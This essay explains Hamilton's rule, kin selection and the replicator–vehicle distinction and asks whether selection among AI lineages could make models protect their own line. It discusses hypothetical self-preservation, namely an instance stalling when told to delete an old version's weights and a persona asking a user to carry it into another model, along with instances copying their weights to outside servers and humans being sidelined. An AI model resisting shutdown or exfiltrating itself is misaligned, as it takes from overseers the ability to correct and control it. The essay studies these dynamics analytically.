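# Inclusive fitness and gene-centred evolution as a model for AI lineage goals

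## Kin selection and the gene's-eye view of evolution

Inclusive fitness, a concept the English biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, explains why an animal may reduce its own chances of reproducing to improve those of its relatives. Over the next two decades other biologists, above all Richard Dawkins, built on it to develop the gene's-eye view of evolution, in which genes compete and bodies are the means by which they multiply. Some writers on artificial intelligence now apply the same reasoning to AI systems. A company can run thousands of identically trained copies of a model at once, and it builds later models out of earlier ones. If some models leave more successors than others, and successors resemble their predecessors, something like natural selection may be at work. The question is whether that pressure would make AI systems care about the survival of models like themselves.

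The answer depends on what the biological theory claims, which is narrower than the thought that animals look after their families.

### The puzzle of altruism

Biologists call a behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises another organism's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* stresses that the definition depends on reproductive consequences rather than intentions, so an insect with no conscious thought can qualify. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls that warn the others but draw the predator's attention to the caller. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed that night. The sterile workers of ant, bee, wasp and termite colonies go furthest, spending their lives feeding larvae and defending the nest and leaving no offspring.

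On the face of it, natural selection should have removed such altruism. A monkey that keeps quiet still hears the others' calls but avoids the risk of calling, so over the generations the quiet ones should take over. Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a tribe of self-sacrificing members would defeat other tribes, and many biologists of the mid-twentieth century assumed that evolution works for the good of the group or the species. In the 1960s George C. Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that selection between groups is usually too weak for that, because individuals breed much faster than groups form and die out. Dawkins called the problem "subversion from within". One selfish mutant in a group of altruists takes help, gives none and leaves more offspring than its neighbours, and its descendants can take over the group before competition with other groups has any effect.

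### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, started from a kind of sacrifice that nobody found puzzling, parental care. A parent that spends itself on its young gives something up, yet a gene that disposes parents to do so can spread, because each child has a half chance of carrying that gene too. Nothing in this reasoning requires the recipient to be a child. A full brother or sister also has a half chance of carrying a copy from the same parent; for a half-sibling the chance is a quarter, and for a first cousin an eighth. So a gene can become commoner by making its bearer help any of these relatives, provided that the help does enough good and costs little enough. (A "gene for helping" here means only a gene that makes helping somewhat more likely.)

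Hamilton's rule states the condition. Selection favours helping when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the actor's loss and *b* the recipient's gain, both in reproductive success, and *r* is the relatedness between them. In Hamilton's paper *r* is the expected fraction of a relative's genes that are "identical by descent" with the actor's, meaning that both inherited them from the same ancestor. Later biologists generalised it, and a textbook note, CSHL Press' *Hamilton's Rule*, treats it as a regression coefficient.

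Biologists often illustrate the rule with a quip attributed to J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. If every life is worth one unit of future reproduction, the cost to the actor of dying is *c* = 1. Saving two brothers gives *b* = 2, and with *r* = ½, *rb* is 1. Saving eight first cousins also gives *rb* = ⅛ × 8 = 1, so Haldane's bargain only breaks even in both cases. Hamilton's own version correctly requires "more than two brothers, or four half-brothers, or eight first cousins". A third brother raises *rb* to 1.5 and a ninth cousin raises it to 1.125, and in either case a gene for the sacrifice would spread. These totals depend on the assumption that all the lives are worth the same amount of future reproduction. A brother too old to breed adds nothing to *b*, however many years the sacrifice gives him.

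In Hamilton's example, a bird's alarm call adds a little risk to the caller and removes much more from a neighbour that had not noticed the predator. If the neighbour is a sibling, selection favours the call once the risk removed is more than double the risk added. The same arithmetic limits selfishness. A habit of taking food from siblings can spread only if the taker gains at least half of what the sibling loses. Between clones, *r* is 1, so selection does not oppose a transfer in which one individual loses exactly what the other gains.

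The rule at least removes the paradox of the sterile workers. A worker has no offspring, but her labour increases the number of her siblings. Ants, bees and wasps are also haplodiploid, meaning that males hatch from unfertilised eggs and carry a single set of genes. A father's sperm are therefore all genetically identical, so full sisters share three quarters of their genes with each other but only half with their own daughters. Biologists once thought this was the main reason workers are sterile. They now dispute how much it explains, because a worker shares only a quarter of her genes with her brothers, which cancels the advantage in a colony that raises both sexes equally, and because termites have sterile workers without haplodiploidy. There is better evidence for the rule's broader prediction that animals favour relatives. In various bird species, non-breeding helpers are much more likely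 to help relatives raise young than to help unrelated pairs, and Japanese macaques mainly help close kin in fights.

The term *r* represents a correlation between giving help and receiving it. The Stanford entry illustrates this with a game in which organisms meet in pairs. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each, and two selfish individuals get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. If pairs form at random, both types have the same chance of meeting an altruist, and the selfish type does better with either partner, so altruism dies out. If altruists are rare but meet one another five times in eleven, they average 11 × 5/11 = 5 units, the same as the selfish majority, and altruism spreads if the proportion is any higher. Kinship is the most common way for altruists to end up together, but Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*,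 note that *r* now covers any relevant genetic similarity, whatever its cause.

### Counting inclusive fitness

The rule adds up an individual's inclusive fitness, which is its effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, each weighted by relatedness (*r*). Hamilton starts with the number of offspring the individual actually raises, removes whatever part is due to the help or harm of others, and then adds the help and harm the individual does to others, multiplied by *r*.

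A common mistake in calculating inclusive fitness is to add up the offspring of all one's relatives, common enough that the biologist Alan Grafen published a paper in 1982 titled "How Not to Measure Inclusive Fitness". For example, two sisters who live far apart, have two children each and do not help each other should each score 2. Crediting each sister with half of the other's children would give each a score of 3, a total of 6 from only four children. Help changes the score. In an example from Maynard Smith's review of Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype* in the London Review of Books, a helper's inclusive fitness rises by one half when she helps her sister raise a child the sister "would not otherwise have". If the elder sister helps the younger raise a third child in this way, the elder scores 2½. The younger still scores 2, although she has three children, because the third exists thanks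 to her sister's help and is already counted in her sister's score.

Why should a sum of this kind predict evolution? Hamilton's derivation rests on a piece of bookkeeping. He splits every effect that an individual has on a relative into two parts. A fraction *r* of it falls on genes that the relative shares with the actor by descent. The remaining 1 − *r* falls on the relative's other genes, and these are on average a fair sample of the population, so that helping them multiplies each variant in the proportions in which it already exists. Hamilton calls this remainder the diluting effect, and it has no influence on which variant gains. Write *p* for the frequency of a gene variant, *R* for the average inclusive fitness of the individuals that carry it, *R̄* for the average over the whole population, and *T̄* for the average of all effects on reproduction, diluting ones included. The change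 in frequency over one generation is then

Δ*p* = *p*(*R* − *R̄*) / *T̄*

and the variant becomes commoner exactly when its carriers have more inclusive fitness than the average. The same algebra gives the speed. A gene that benefits its carriers' siblings spreads at half the rate of a gene that gives the same benefit to the carriers themselves.

The result holds under certain conditions, several of which Hamilton stated. Selection has to be slow, or the ordinary values of *r* are no longer accurate. The model does not apply to a new mutation, which relatives may not yet share. The size of an effect must not depend on the recipient's genes. In *Hamilton's Two Conceptions of Social Fitness* (2016), the philosopher of biology Jonathan Birch isolates two of the assumptions. One is that the effects of separate acts roughly add up. The other, which Birch calls actor's control, is that each effect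 belongs to one actor whose genes govern it. Where actor's control fails, inclusive fitness is the wrong measure, but the older method may still work. It counts all the offspring that each individual actually has, including those due to help from others.

Researchers have argued at length, and sometimes bitterly, over how much this matters. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, takes a middle position that seems fair. On this view, the assumptions are unlikely to be exactly true of any real population, and the most general version of Hamilton's rule is a poor tool for prediction, but it remains a good framework for organising research on social behaviour. If the rule is carried over to another domain, it will probably help to sort cases, but numerical forecasts based on it should be treated with caution.

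### Replicators and vehicles

Hamilton's formula tracks the frequency of a gene, although it can be read as being about organisms and their relatives. Williams, in a 1966 book, and Dawkins, in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), made that fact central to the theory. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, sets out the reasoning. Sexual reproduction breaks up each organism's particular combination of genes, so the combination lasts only as long as the organism. A gene can persist as copies for thousands of generations, long enough for selection to build on small advantages. Dawkins concluded that the gene is the unit of selection. Critics such as Stephen Jay Gould answered that selection acts on whole organisms and never on a gene by itself.

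Both sides had a point, because the phrase "unit of selection" was used in two senses. Dawkins separated them in 1982 by distinguishing replicators from vehicles. A replicator, such as a gene, passes on its structure largely intact when it is copied. A vehicle, such as an organism, carries replicators and acts in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) gives the example of swift deer, which escape predators and leave more fawns. The deer are the vehicles, and the genes that tend to make them swift are the replicators.

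The philosopher David Hull had made nearly the same distinction in 1980, using "interactor" instead of "vehicle". An interactor is an entity that interacts with its environment as a single whole, in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. The two terms cover much the same things, but Dawkins describes the vehicle as a machine that serves its replicators, whereas Hull treats the two roles as equally important. They also disagreed about asexual organisms, which Hull was willing to call replicators, while Dawkins applied the term only to their genomes. Hull added a third term, "lineage", for the line of ancestors and descendants that changes over time as a result of replication and interaction.

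Selection builds adaptations around replicators that could be the ancestors of an indefinitely long line of copies and that have some influence on their own chances of being copied. Dawkins uses both properties to classify replicators. To illustrate the first, he contrasts the DNA in a hen's egg, which could start such a line, with the DNA in her wing, which dies with her.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to the replicator concept because genes do not copy themselves; the cell's proteins copy them, using the gene as a template. Godfrey-Smith accepts this point but thinks the concept survives as long as "replicator" implies no special power of self-copying. He also argues that evolution by natural selection can in principle happen without replicators, in populations where no unit persists intact from one generation to the next. So whatever plays the gene's role in another system,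 exact copying is convenient for the theory but may not be required.

### What "selfish" means

In Dawkins's usage, a gene is selfish if its effects increase the number of its copies in later generations. A gene has no motives, and a selfish gene may well produce a self-sacrificing animal, as Hamilton's rule predicts under the right conditions. Dawkins's prose sometimes blurs the distinction between a gene's effect on copying and a motive. Godfrey-Smith finds "subtle attributions of agency" in it and regards the idea that genes are the ultimate beneficiaries of evolution as a metaphor, because once biologists have established which entities multiplied and why, there is no further fact about whom evolution was for. Animals, too, can behave as though they were maximising their inclusive fitness without wanting to maximise it.

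In 1979 Dawkins published "Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection", two of which bear on AI. One is the idea that animals would have to calculate relatedness. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had objected that many human languages lack words for fractions, so even their speakers, let alone animals, could hardly work out that cousins have a relatedness of one eighth. Dawkins replied that a snail grows its shell in a logarithmic spiral without using logarithms. Selection only requires that help reach relatives often enough, and a crude habit can achieve that. Where animals stay near their birthplace, a tendency to help whoever is close by will mostly benefit kin. Similarly, birds feed the chicks in their own nest, which are usually kin, though cuckoos exploit this habit by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

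The other misunderstanding is that selection should favour kindness to everyone because any two members of a species share nearly all of their DNA. They do share it, more than 99 per cent in humans, but selection for helping depends on how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the gene for helping. Hamilton's diluting effect shows why. If nine tenths of a population carry the gene, help to random strangers multiplies carriers and non-carriers in the existing ratio of nine to one. The gene becomes no more common, while helping reduces the carriers' own reproduction. Dawkins illustrates this with two imaginary strategies. In a population whose members help everybody, a rare mutant that helps only its kin receives as much help as anyone else but gives its own to probable fellow carriers, so it spreads. A rare universal helper among kin-helpers gives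 most of its help to competitors, so it does not spread.

### Terms for AI systems

A language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to text. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, any number of times, without the reshuffling that genes undergo in sexual reproduction.

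An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and its own context, which is the text it works from. When a million people use the same model on the same afternoon, they use many instances that share the same weights but may not be able to see one another's conversations.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an existing model, for example to make it better at answering medical questions. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model comes to respond like the old one even if their weights look nothing alike. An AI lineage is a set of models that descend from one another through exact copying, fine-tuning or distillation.

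A lineage goal is the aim of making one's own line of models, rather than a single instance, survive or spread. A lineage-preserving disposition is a tendency to act in ways that keep the line going, with or without that aim. A worker bee has such a disposition, and biologists need not assume that she has the goal. Suppose an operator tells an AI instance to delete the last copy of an older version's weights, and the instance stalls. It has a lineage goal if it stalls so that its line will continue, but at most the disposition if it stalls because training has made it reluctant to delete anything that nobody can restore. An instance that resists only the ending of its own session may have a goal of self-preservation, but that goal does not concern its lineage.

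## Deciding what is copied and what acts in an AI lineage

Applying Hamilton's rule to AI systems means deciding what corresponds to the gene, whose shared copies determine relatedness, and what corresponds to the organism, which bears the costs and receives the benefits. In animals this is rarely difficult, but AI systems offer several candidates for each role, and the choice changes what the theory predicts.

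The theory does not require DNA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Williams defined an evolutionary gene as any hereditary information for which selection is several times stronger than the rate of spontaneous change. Dawkins defined a replicator more broadly, as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". That covers almost everything, but Dawkins also gave three basic properties for comparing candidates: copying fidelity, longevity and fecundity (the number of copies made). Longevity here means how long the pattern lasts, not how long any physical copy does. A DNA molecule loses half its substance each time it replicates, but its sequence survives.

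### Candidates for the replicator

The weight file has perfect fidelity and can be very fecund. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the most popular language models have millions of downloads and the least popular have none, as the blogger bturtel notes in *Darwin's LLMs*. The file's longevity is less certain, because it lasts as long as someone stores it but companies soon move on to new models. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, estimate that one cycle of training and deployment takes roughly three months to a year. If the next model starts as a modified copy, much of the old file's content carries on after the file itself drops out of use.

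Biology has a precedent for treating the whole file as one unit. Dawkins accepted that an asexual organism's entire genome counts as a replicator, because nothing breaks it up. It also does not matter that engineers and servers copy the file, since genes do not copy themselves either, and viruses need a host cell's machinery.

A model's stored file, from which developers make successors, is like the DNA in a hen's egg. The copy of that file that a server loads into memory to answer questions is like the DNA in her wing. A model in use influences its chances of being copied, because people copy models whose behaviour they like. An archived file that nobody runs has almost no such influence.

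bturtel prefers a smaller unit. On this view the replicator is not the whole model but the traits, and the patterns of weights behind them, that make people more likely to copy it. A trait such as careful checking of code can outlast any one file, because a fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's traits unless the new training overwrites them. Several different files can carry it, so it may also exist in more copies. Its fidelity is lower, because retraining can weaken or distort it. There is a conceptual problem as well. A replicator has to pass on its structure, and a trait is an effect of structure. A deer's swiftness is not a replicator, although the genes that contribute to it are. Patterns of weights would qualify if researchers could pick them out in the file and follow them from model to model.

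A company produces a model's weights from a training recipe, meaning its code, data and settings. Lo and Zhao define a lineage as instances that share a heritable policy, such as those of one model family or one training recipe. A company can copy a recipe exactly, and parts of it may persist through many models, even when each begins from fresh random weights. Few copies exist, though, because training is expensive and companies guard their methods. Copying a recipe exactly also doesn't guarantee an identical model, since two runs with different random starting values produce different weights. An instance that answers customers' questions has little influence on the code that will train its successor, but this may change as AI systems do more of the design work. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) starts from the prospect that future systems' traits will depend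 partly on how well earlier systems designed and propagated their descendants.

A prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave, is easier to copy than any of these, and the same prompt can open millions of conversations. Developers already put prompts through a kind of selection, using software that generates variants, scores them and keeps the best. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) counts this among the trends that could lead to open-ended evolution. But developers rewrite prompts freely, so most do not last long. A persona, the character that a model presents, might last longer. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on what counts as an individual AI, includes a story written by ChatGPT in which a persona that faces replacement asks its user to save their conversations and train another, freely available model on them. The copy would be imprecise, but the persona would have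 moved to weights with a different ancestry. Selection on personas would therefore favour the survival of a character, whether or not its original line of models survives.

When a model is deployed as many exact copies, the weight file is the best candidate for what is copied. Retraining changes the file, so across retrained models it makes more sense to track the trait and treat the weights as its carrier. This is possible because, as Godfrey-Smith points out, evolution can happen without exact replicators.

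### Why a weight file is not a gene

Genes come in alternative versions, called alleles, that can occupy the same place on a chromosome. Dawkins sees the basic competition in evolution as one between these alleles. Each chromosome has room for only one of them at that place, so an allele can become more common only if its rivals become less common. Genes at other places are part of its surroundings, like food or temperature. When a gene for helping spreads, it replaces the allele that doesn't produce helping.

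A weight file has billions of numbered positions, but none of them holds "help copies" in one model and "do not help copies" in another. Each behaviour depends on many weights, which also contribute to other behaviours. Models also lack recombination, the shuffling of genes in sexual organisms. A commenter on the biologist Holly Elmore's blog observed that recombination depends on matching copies of each chromosome, and that a neural network's parameters have no equivalent. Developers do sometimes merge models fine-tuned from the same model by averaging their weights position by position. This is a little closer to recombination, but it blends the weights, whereas recombination passes on intact pieces.

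The lack of alleles makes selection harder to detect. Sex moves an allele through many different bodies, so over the generations its success reflects its own effects. A disposition in a weight file is copied with everything else in the file. Suppose half the copies in use are of model A, which writes good code and also tends to protect its copies, and half are of model B, which writes worse code and has no such tendency. If every customer moves to A for its code, the protective tendency spreads from half the population to all of it without having contributed to A's success, which biologists call hitchhiking.

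A "gene for" helping copies therefore has to become a heritable difference in disposition. Two variants of a model differ in how often they act to keep their line going, and their copies and successors inherit the difference. The variants should also be alike in other respects, to show that selection favours the disposition itself. This is close to what biologists mean by a gene for helping. Under Williams's definition, the difference must also persist. If each round of retraining wipes it out in a tenth of the descendants, a one per cent advantage in copying will not preserve it.

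### Candidates for the vehicle

Gould and Lloyd (1999) argued in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection* that vehicles, which Hull called interactors, exist at several levels, including genes and organisms. An AI lineage can therefore have more than one kind of vehicle at once. For each candidate, one can ask whether its success or failure changes which weights people copy.

The single instance looks most like an organism because it holds a conversation or carries out a task, but its boundaries can be unclear. According to *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for AI agents, what people take for one agent is often a group of instances based on several models. Such an agent resembles a grafted apple tree, whose roots and branches have different genes. A bigger problem with the comparison is that one instance's performance hardly affects copying. If an instance repairs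 a customer's program, the AI company does not make more copies of that instance as a result.

A team of instances has a better claim when its members produce the result together. Lo and Zhao mention that in September 2026 OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Success on that scale can raise demand for a model and would be hard to credit to any one agent.

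The deployed product consists of the model together with its prompt, tools and interface. Customers choose between products, so a product's success or failure has the clearest effect on copying. Customers need not choose products that are good for them. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) draws a comparison with women who prefer unfaithful men. This preference may harm the women and still spread, if their sons are also unfaithful and father many children. The post raises the question of whether similar mechanisms apply to AI models. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also look beyond the bare model, and want risk assessors to examine the whole system around it for the capacity to evolve.

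The company resembles a vehicle in that it protects the weights, pays for the servers and may go out of business if its models fail. But people in the company also decide which models get computing resources, and in that respect they are more like breeders. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce, as the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) points out in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. A company can also replace its model with an unrelated one and carry on, which no animal can do with its genome.

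### Shutting down one of 10,000 instances

Suppose a company runs 10,000 instances of one model. Each starts from the same stored weights, not from an older instance, and ends after working through a task. No instance changes the weights. If an operator shuts one down halfway through its task, should we expect it to resist?

The 10,000 instances are more like cells in one body than identical siblings. Hamilton's *b* and *c* are gains and losses in reproduction. Siblings can have offspring, but an instance normally has none to lose, and neither does any other instance that it might help. A skin cell likewise carries the full genome and does useful work but leaves no descendants in the next generation. It furthers its genes only by helping to keep alive the body that makes eggs or sperm. The sterile worker is an equally good comparison, and better in one respect, because workers act separately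 and can take on different tasks. A worker's effect on the spread of her genes depends on another individual's reproduction. For an instance, the equivalent of that reproduction is the copying of the stored file.

An instance can still leave a trace in later models if the company trains its next model on the instance's transcripts. Body cells, too, occasionally start their own lineages. In the transmissible cancers that Rainey describes, tumour cells spread among dogs, among Tasmanian devils or among shellfish, and evolve over many generations. An instance would escape in a similar way if it copied its weights to an outside server and ran them there.

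How much a shutdown matters depends on what counts as the individual. *The Pando Problem* takes its name from an aspen grove in Utah whose around 47,000 genetically identical trunks share one root system. Felling one trunk leaves the others standing, so each trunk is in a sense an individual, but so is the whole grove.

If an instance were an organism with its own reproduction, a shutdown would be death before breeding, and selection would favour resistance unless the shutdown helped enough relatives. If it is a cell in a larger body, losing it matters little, because the company can start a replacement from the same file. Selection would then favour instances that stop without resisting, just as animal bodies shed cells constantly and many damaged cells destroy themselves. Any disposition to preserve the lineage would appear only when someone threatened the stored weights or the whole deployment.

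If the vehicle is a team, the prediction about shutdown depends on what the instance knows. If it holds the only record of an important result, selection might favour passing on notes early, which does not require resisting shutdown. If the vehicle is the product, resistance is a disadvantage, because customers have good reason to abandon software they cannot stop. If it is the company, even retiring the whole model can be an advantage when a better one replaces it. Resisting shutdown therefore fits the theory well only if the vehicle is the instance itself, which is the choice with the least support.

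Lo and Zhao nevertheless treat the instance as the individual in their mathematical model and give it offspring, because the revenue an instance earns can finance more instances. This is reasonable as an average, although the company receives the money and decides what to run next. In the model, an instance can spend a fraction *c* of its resources on serving humans or put everything into replication. Each generation has a probability *p* of a failure that hits all the instances of a lineage together, after which humans preferentially restore the instances that served them.

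With the same numbers in their formulas, the choice of vehicle alone can change how often the fastest-growing lineage serves humans. Suppose that *c* is 10 per cent and *p* is 5 per cent, that humans never misjudge which instances served them and offer no other reward, and that a lineage's own capacity to recover is one fifth of what humans can provide. If instances act independently, the fastest-growing lineage is one in which 31 per cent of them serve humans, as a kind of insurance. If the whole lineage acts as one, it cannot hedge in this way, and the fastest-growing lineage never serves humans. Halving the lineage's own capacity to recover raises the share that serves humans to about 40 per cent when instances act independently and to 100 per cent when the lineage acts as one.

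### AI lineages as evolving individuals

All this assumes that AI lineages reproduce in a Darwinian sense, which is disputed. Rainey says evolution by natural selection needs a population of entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, whereas today's large language models show "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, and each version keeps the improvements of the last. Rainey sees this as change in an enduring system, closer to Lamarck's inheritance of acquired characteristics than to parents having offspring. bturtel, by contrast, concludes that AI models already evolve by natural selection, because they vary, modified copies resemble their parents, and developers copy some far more than others.

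The two may have different models in mind. Rainey's description fits a company that runs one service and replaces each version with the next. It fits less well where anyone can download the weights, because one parent model can have many modified descendants in use at once. Rainey also acknowledges that AI blurs the boundary between evolution and design, which makes it unclear what should count as reproduction.

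Szathmáry helped create the theory of major evolutionary transitions, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger individual, as cells did in the first multicellular organisms. Müller and colleagues suggest that AI could bring another such shift in the units of evolution, and propose that regulators treat model variants as genetic material. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, announcing their paper, noted that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they overstate how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. They grant that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability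 could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

The evolving individual might also include people. Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. For that to happen, the combination would have to reproduce. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey imagined a society that gives every child an AI system derived from those its parents used, so that human-AI pairs would have descendant pairs that resemble them. Alternatively, AI lineages that already reproduce on their own could form partnerships with humans. Companies might also begin to reproduce. If a portable AI system contained all of a firm's routines, training methods and decision structures, someone could copy it into a new setting and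 recruit staff, and the new firm would resemble its parent.

Selection on such composites would favour whatever helps the pair or the firm to reproduce. An AI that spread its own weights at its partners' expense would be more like a cancer than a loyal relative. Selection would not necessarily favour the humans either. Rainey compares the possible outcome with the origin of complex cells, when two microbes joined. One gave rise to the nucleus, which came to control the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genome. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and having created AI would not protect them.

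## Applying Hamilton's rule to identical copies

Two instances of one model have identical weights, but this alone does not show that their relatedness (*r*) is 1, or that selection should make them completely altruistic towards each other. A worker bee shares three quarters of her genes with a full sister and may die defending the colony. That does not mean an AI instance should do at least as much for its copies.

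The conclusion would not follow even if *r* were always 1. Hamilton's rule would become *b* > *c*, and selection would still act against any sacrifice in which the actor loses more than the recipient gains. An instance that gave up two future copies so that another instance could have one would make its own weights rarer. Identical weights also do not guarantee a relatedness of 1.

### Why identical weights do not settle relatedness

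As Pizzari and Foster (2008) explain in *Sperm Sociality*, biologists calculate relatedness as

*r* = (*p*ᵣ − *p*) / (*p*ₐ − *p*)

where *p*ₐ is the frequency of a gene in the actor, *p*ᵣ is its frequency in the recipients, and *p* is its frequency in the whole population. For AI systems, a heritable disposition to help can take the place of the gene. Subtracting *p* removes the similarity that any two members of the population would have by chance. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, describes *r* as roughly the factor that translates the actor's deviation from the population average into the recipient's deviation.

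Suppose many AI agents, from several developers, compete for the same work, and 10 per cent of them have the disposition. If an agent with the disposition helps only exact copies of itself, *p*ₐ and *p*ᵣ are both 1, and *r* = (1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 1. If it instead helps whichever agents it meets, one recipient in ten has the disposition, and *r* = (0.1 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0. If half its help goes to copies and half to random agents, the frequency among recipients is 0.55, and *r* = 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. The agent's weights are the same in all three cases, but *r* changes with who receives the help. An agent that answers requests on a shared platform, without knowing which model sent them, could easily be in the intermediate case.

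It also matters which trait one measures. Pizzari and Foster stress that relatedness should refer to the gene that drives the behaviour, and that an average over the whole genome is only a proxy for it. With AI systems the proxy can fail in an obvious way. If an operator's prompt makes an instance helpful, another instance with the same weights and a different prompt may not have the trait at all. The weights give a relatedness of 1 and the relevant trait does not. (Models with similar but not identical weights raise further problems of this kind.)

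Depending on the population used for comparison, even close relatives can have negative relatedness. When a honeybee colony has two sister queens, they fight until one is dead, although their relatedness is about 0.25 by the usual measure, since queens are typically half-sisters. Pizzari and Foster explain that the queens compete only with each other, for one place at the head of one colony, so the right population for comparison is the pair. Suppose one queen carries a rare gene on one of her two chromosomes, so that *p*ₐ is 0.5. Her half-sister has a one in four chance of carrying it too, which makes *p*ᵣ 0.125. The pair's average, *p*, is 0.3125, and *r* = (0.125 − 0.3125) / (0.5 − 0.3125) = −1. Two models are in a similar position when a company tests them and will keep only one. If one has the disposition and the other lacks it, *p*ₐ is 1, *p*ᵣ is 0, *p* is 0.5 and *r* is again −1, so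 helping the rival is self-defeating.

If the two candidates are exact copies, *p*ₐ, *p*ᵣ and *p* are all 1, and the formula gives 0/0. Other definitions also fail in this case. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* (2022) sets out a version based on the probability that two individuals carry identical copies of a gene, which also becomes 0/0 when everyone is identical. In the textbook derivation by CSHL Press, *r* is the covariance between an individual's trait and its neighbours' trait, divided by the variance of the trait. If individuals don't differ, the variance is zero and *r* is undefined.

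The algebra reflects a real limit on selection. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, writes the simplest case as

*w̄* Δ*p* = (*rb* − *c*) × Var(*p*)

where *w̄* is average fitness, Δ*p* is the change in the trait's frequency over one generation and Var(*p*) is its variance. For a trait that each individual either has or lacks, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). That comes to 0.09 when 10 per cent of the population has the trait and to about 0.001 when 99.9 per cent has it. The same helpful act, with the same costs and benefits, therefore changes the trait's frequency about 90 times more slowly in the nearly uniform population. At 100 per cent the change is zero, whatever *b* and *c* are.

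If a company runs all its instances on one set of weights, selection among them cannot have produced a disposition to help copies and cannot maintain one. The instances may well have that disposition, but it would have to come from training or from earlier competition against models that lacked it.

Relatedness can also rise without any change in the relatives themselves. In Pizzari and Foster's main example, the sperm of a single male compete to fertilise a female's eggs. If no other male has mated with her, their average relatedness is zero because they are compared only with one another. Once a second male mates with her, the first male's sperm are more closely related to each other than to the average sperm present, and selection can favour altruism among them. Likewise, if a rival model entered a market, relatedness among the copies of an existing model would rise above zero, and selection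 could favour altruism among them.

### What *b* and *c* count

Hamilton's rule measures costs and benefits in reproduction, so for an AI lineage *b* and *c* are numbers of future copies of the weights or, if developers retrain the model, of the disposition that the weights carry. Running time and completed tasks matter only if they change those numbers. When an instance is stopped one hour into an eight-hour job, *c* is therefore close to zero if the operator can restart the work from the stored file. If one instance gives up its session so that another can finish, and neither session affects later copying, *b* and *c* are both zero and the act is not altruism in the biological sense.

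Some events do change the number of copies. Suppose a company will make 100,000 further copies of a model unless it retires the model early. If one abandoned task raises the chance of early retirement by one in ten million, the lineage loses an expected 0.01 copies. If an instance resists a shutdown, and news of this raises the chance by one in a thousand, the lineage loses an expected 100 copies. If the only stored file is deleted before the company has made any of the copies, the lineage loses all 100,000. The numbers are invented, but the differences in scale are realistic enough to show why an instance's lifespan is a poor guide to *c*. With these figures, selection for preserving the lineage would favour an instance that accepts its own shutdown.

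An instance loses more from a shutdown in the exceptional case where it can influence later models, for example through a transcript that the company will use in training.

### When copies compete with copies

Help that increases one individual's reproduction may reduce somebody else's, and the losers may also be relatives. In 1994 the biologist David Queller extended Hamilton's rule to allow for this. Selection favours helping when

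*rb* − *c* − *r*ₑ*d* > 0

where *d* is the reproduction that others lose because the recipient does better, and *r*ₑ is the actor's relatedness to those others.

Suppose an instance helps an exact copy, so *r* = 1, and let *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *d* = 2. If the copies that lose out belong to unrelated models, *r*ₑ is 0 and the total is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2, so selection favours helping. If they are also copies of the helper, *r*ₑ is 1 and the total is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so selection neither favours nor opposes helping. If half are copies of the helper and half belong to unrelated models, *r*ₑ is 0.5 and the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

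A fixed computing budget produces this cancellation. Suppose a company can run at most 10,000 copies of a model. If the recipient's success leads to three additional copies and the helper gives up one, two others must be removed to keep the total at 10,000, so *b* = *c* + *d*. (*r* is still defined because other models exist elsewhere in the market, but this help takes nothing from them.) If the actor is equally related to the recipient and to those who lose out, replacing *d* with *b* − *c* turns the left side of the inequality into −(1 − *r*)*c*. This is zero for exact copies, where *r* = 1, and negative for any less closely related models, however large the benefit.

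Some male fig wasps live under these conditions. They are wingless and mate inside the fruit where they hatched, so each mating one male gains is lost to another male in the same fruit. In some species they have armoured bodies and mandibles that can sever a rival's head. West, Pen and Griffin report in the supplement to *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* that, across species, neither the average level of injury nor the proportion of badly injured males was significantly related to estimated relatedness. When the males in a fruit are mostly brothers, a male that spares one brother only helps him take matings from the others.

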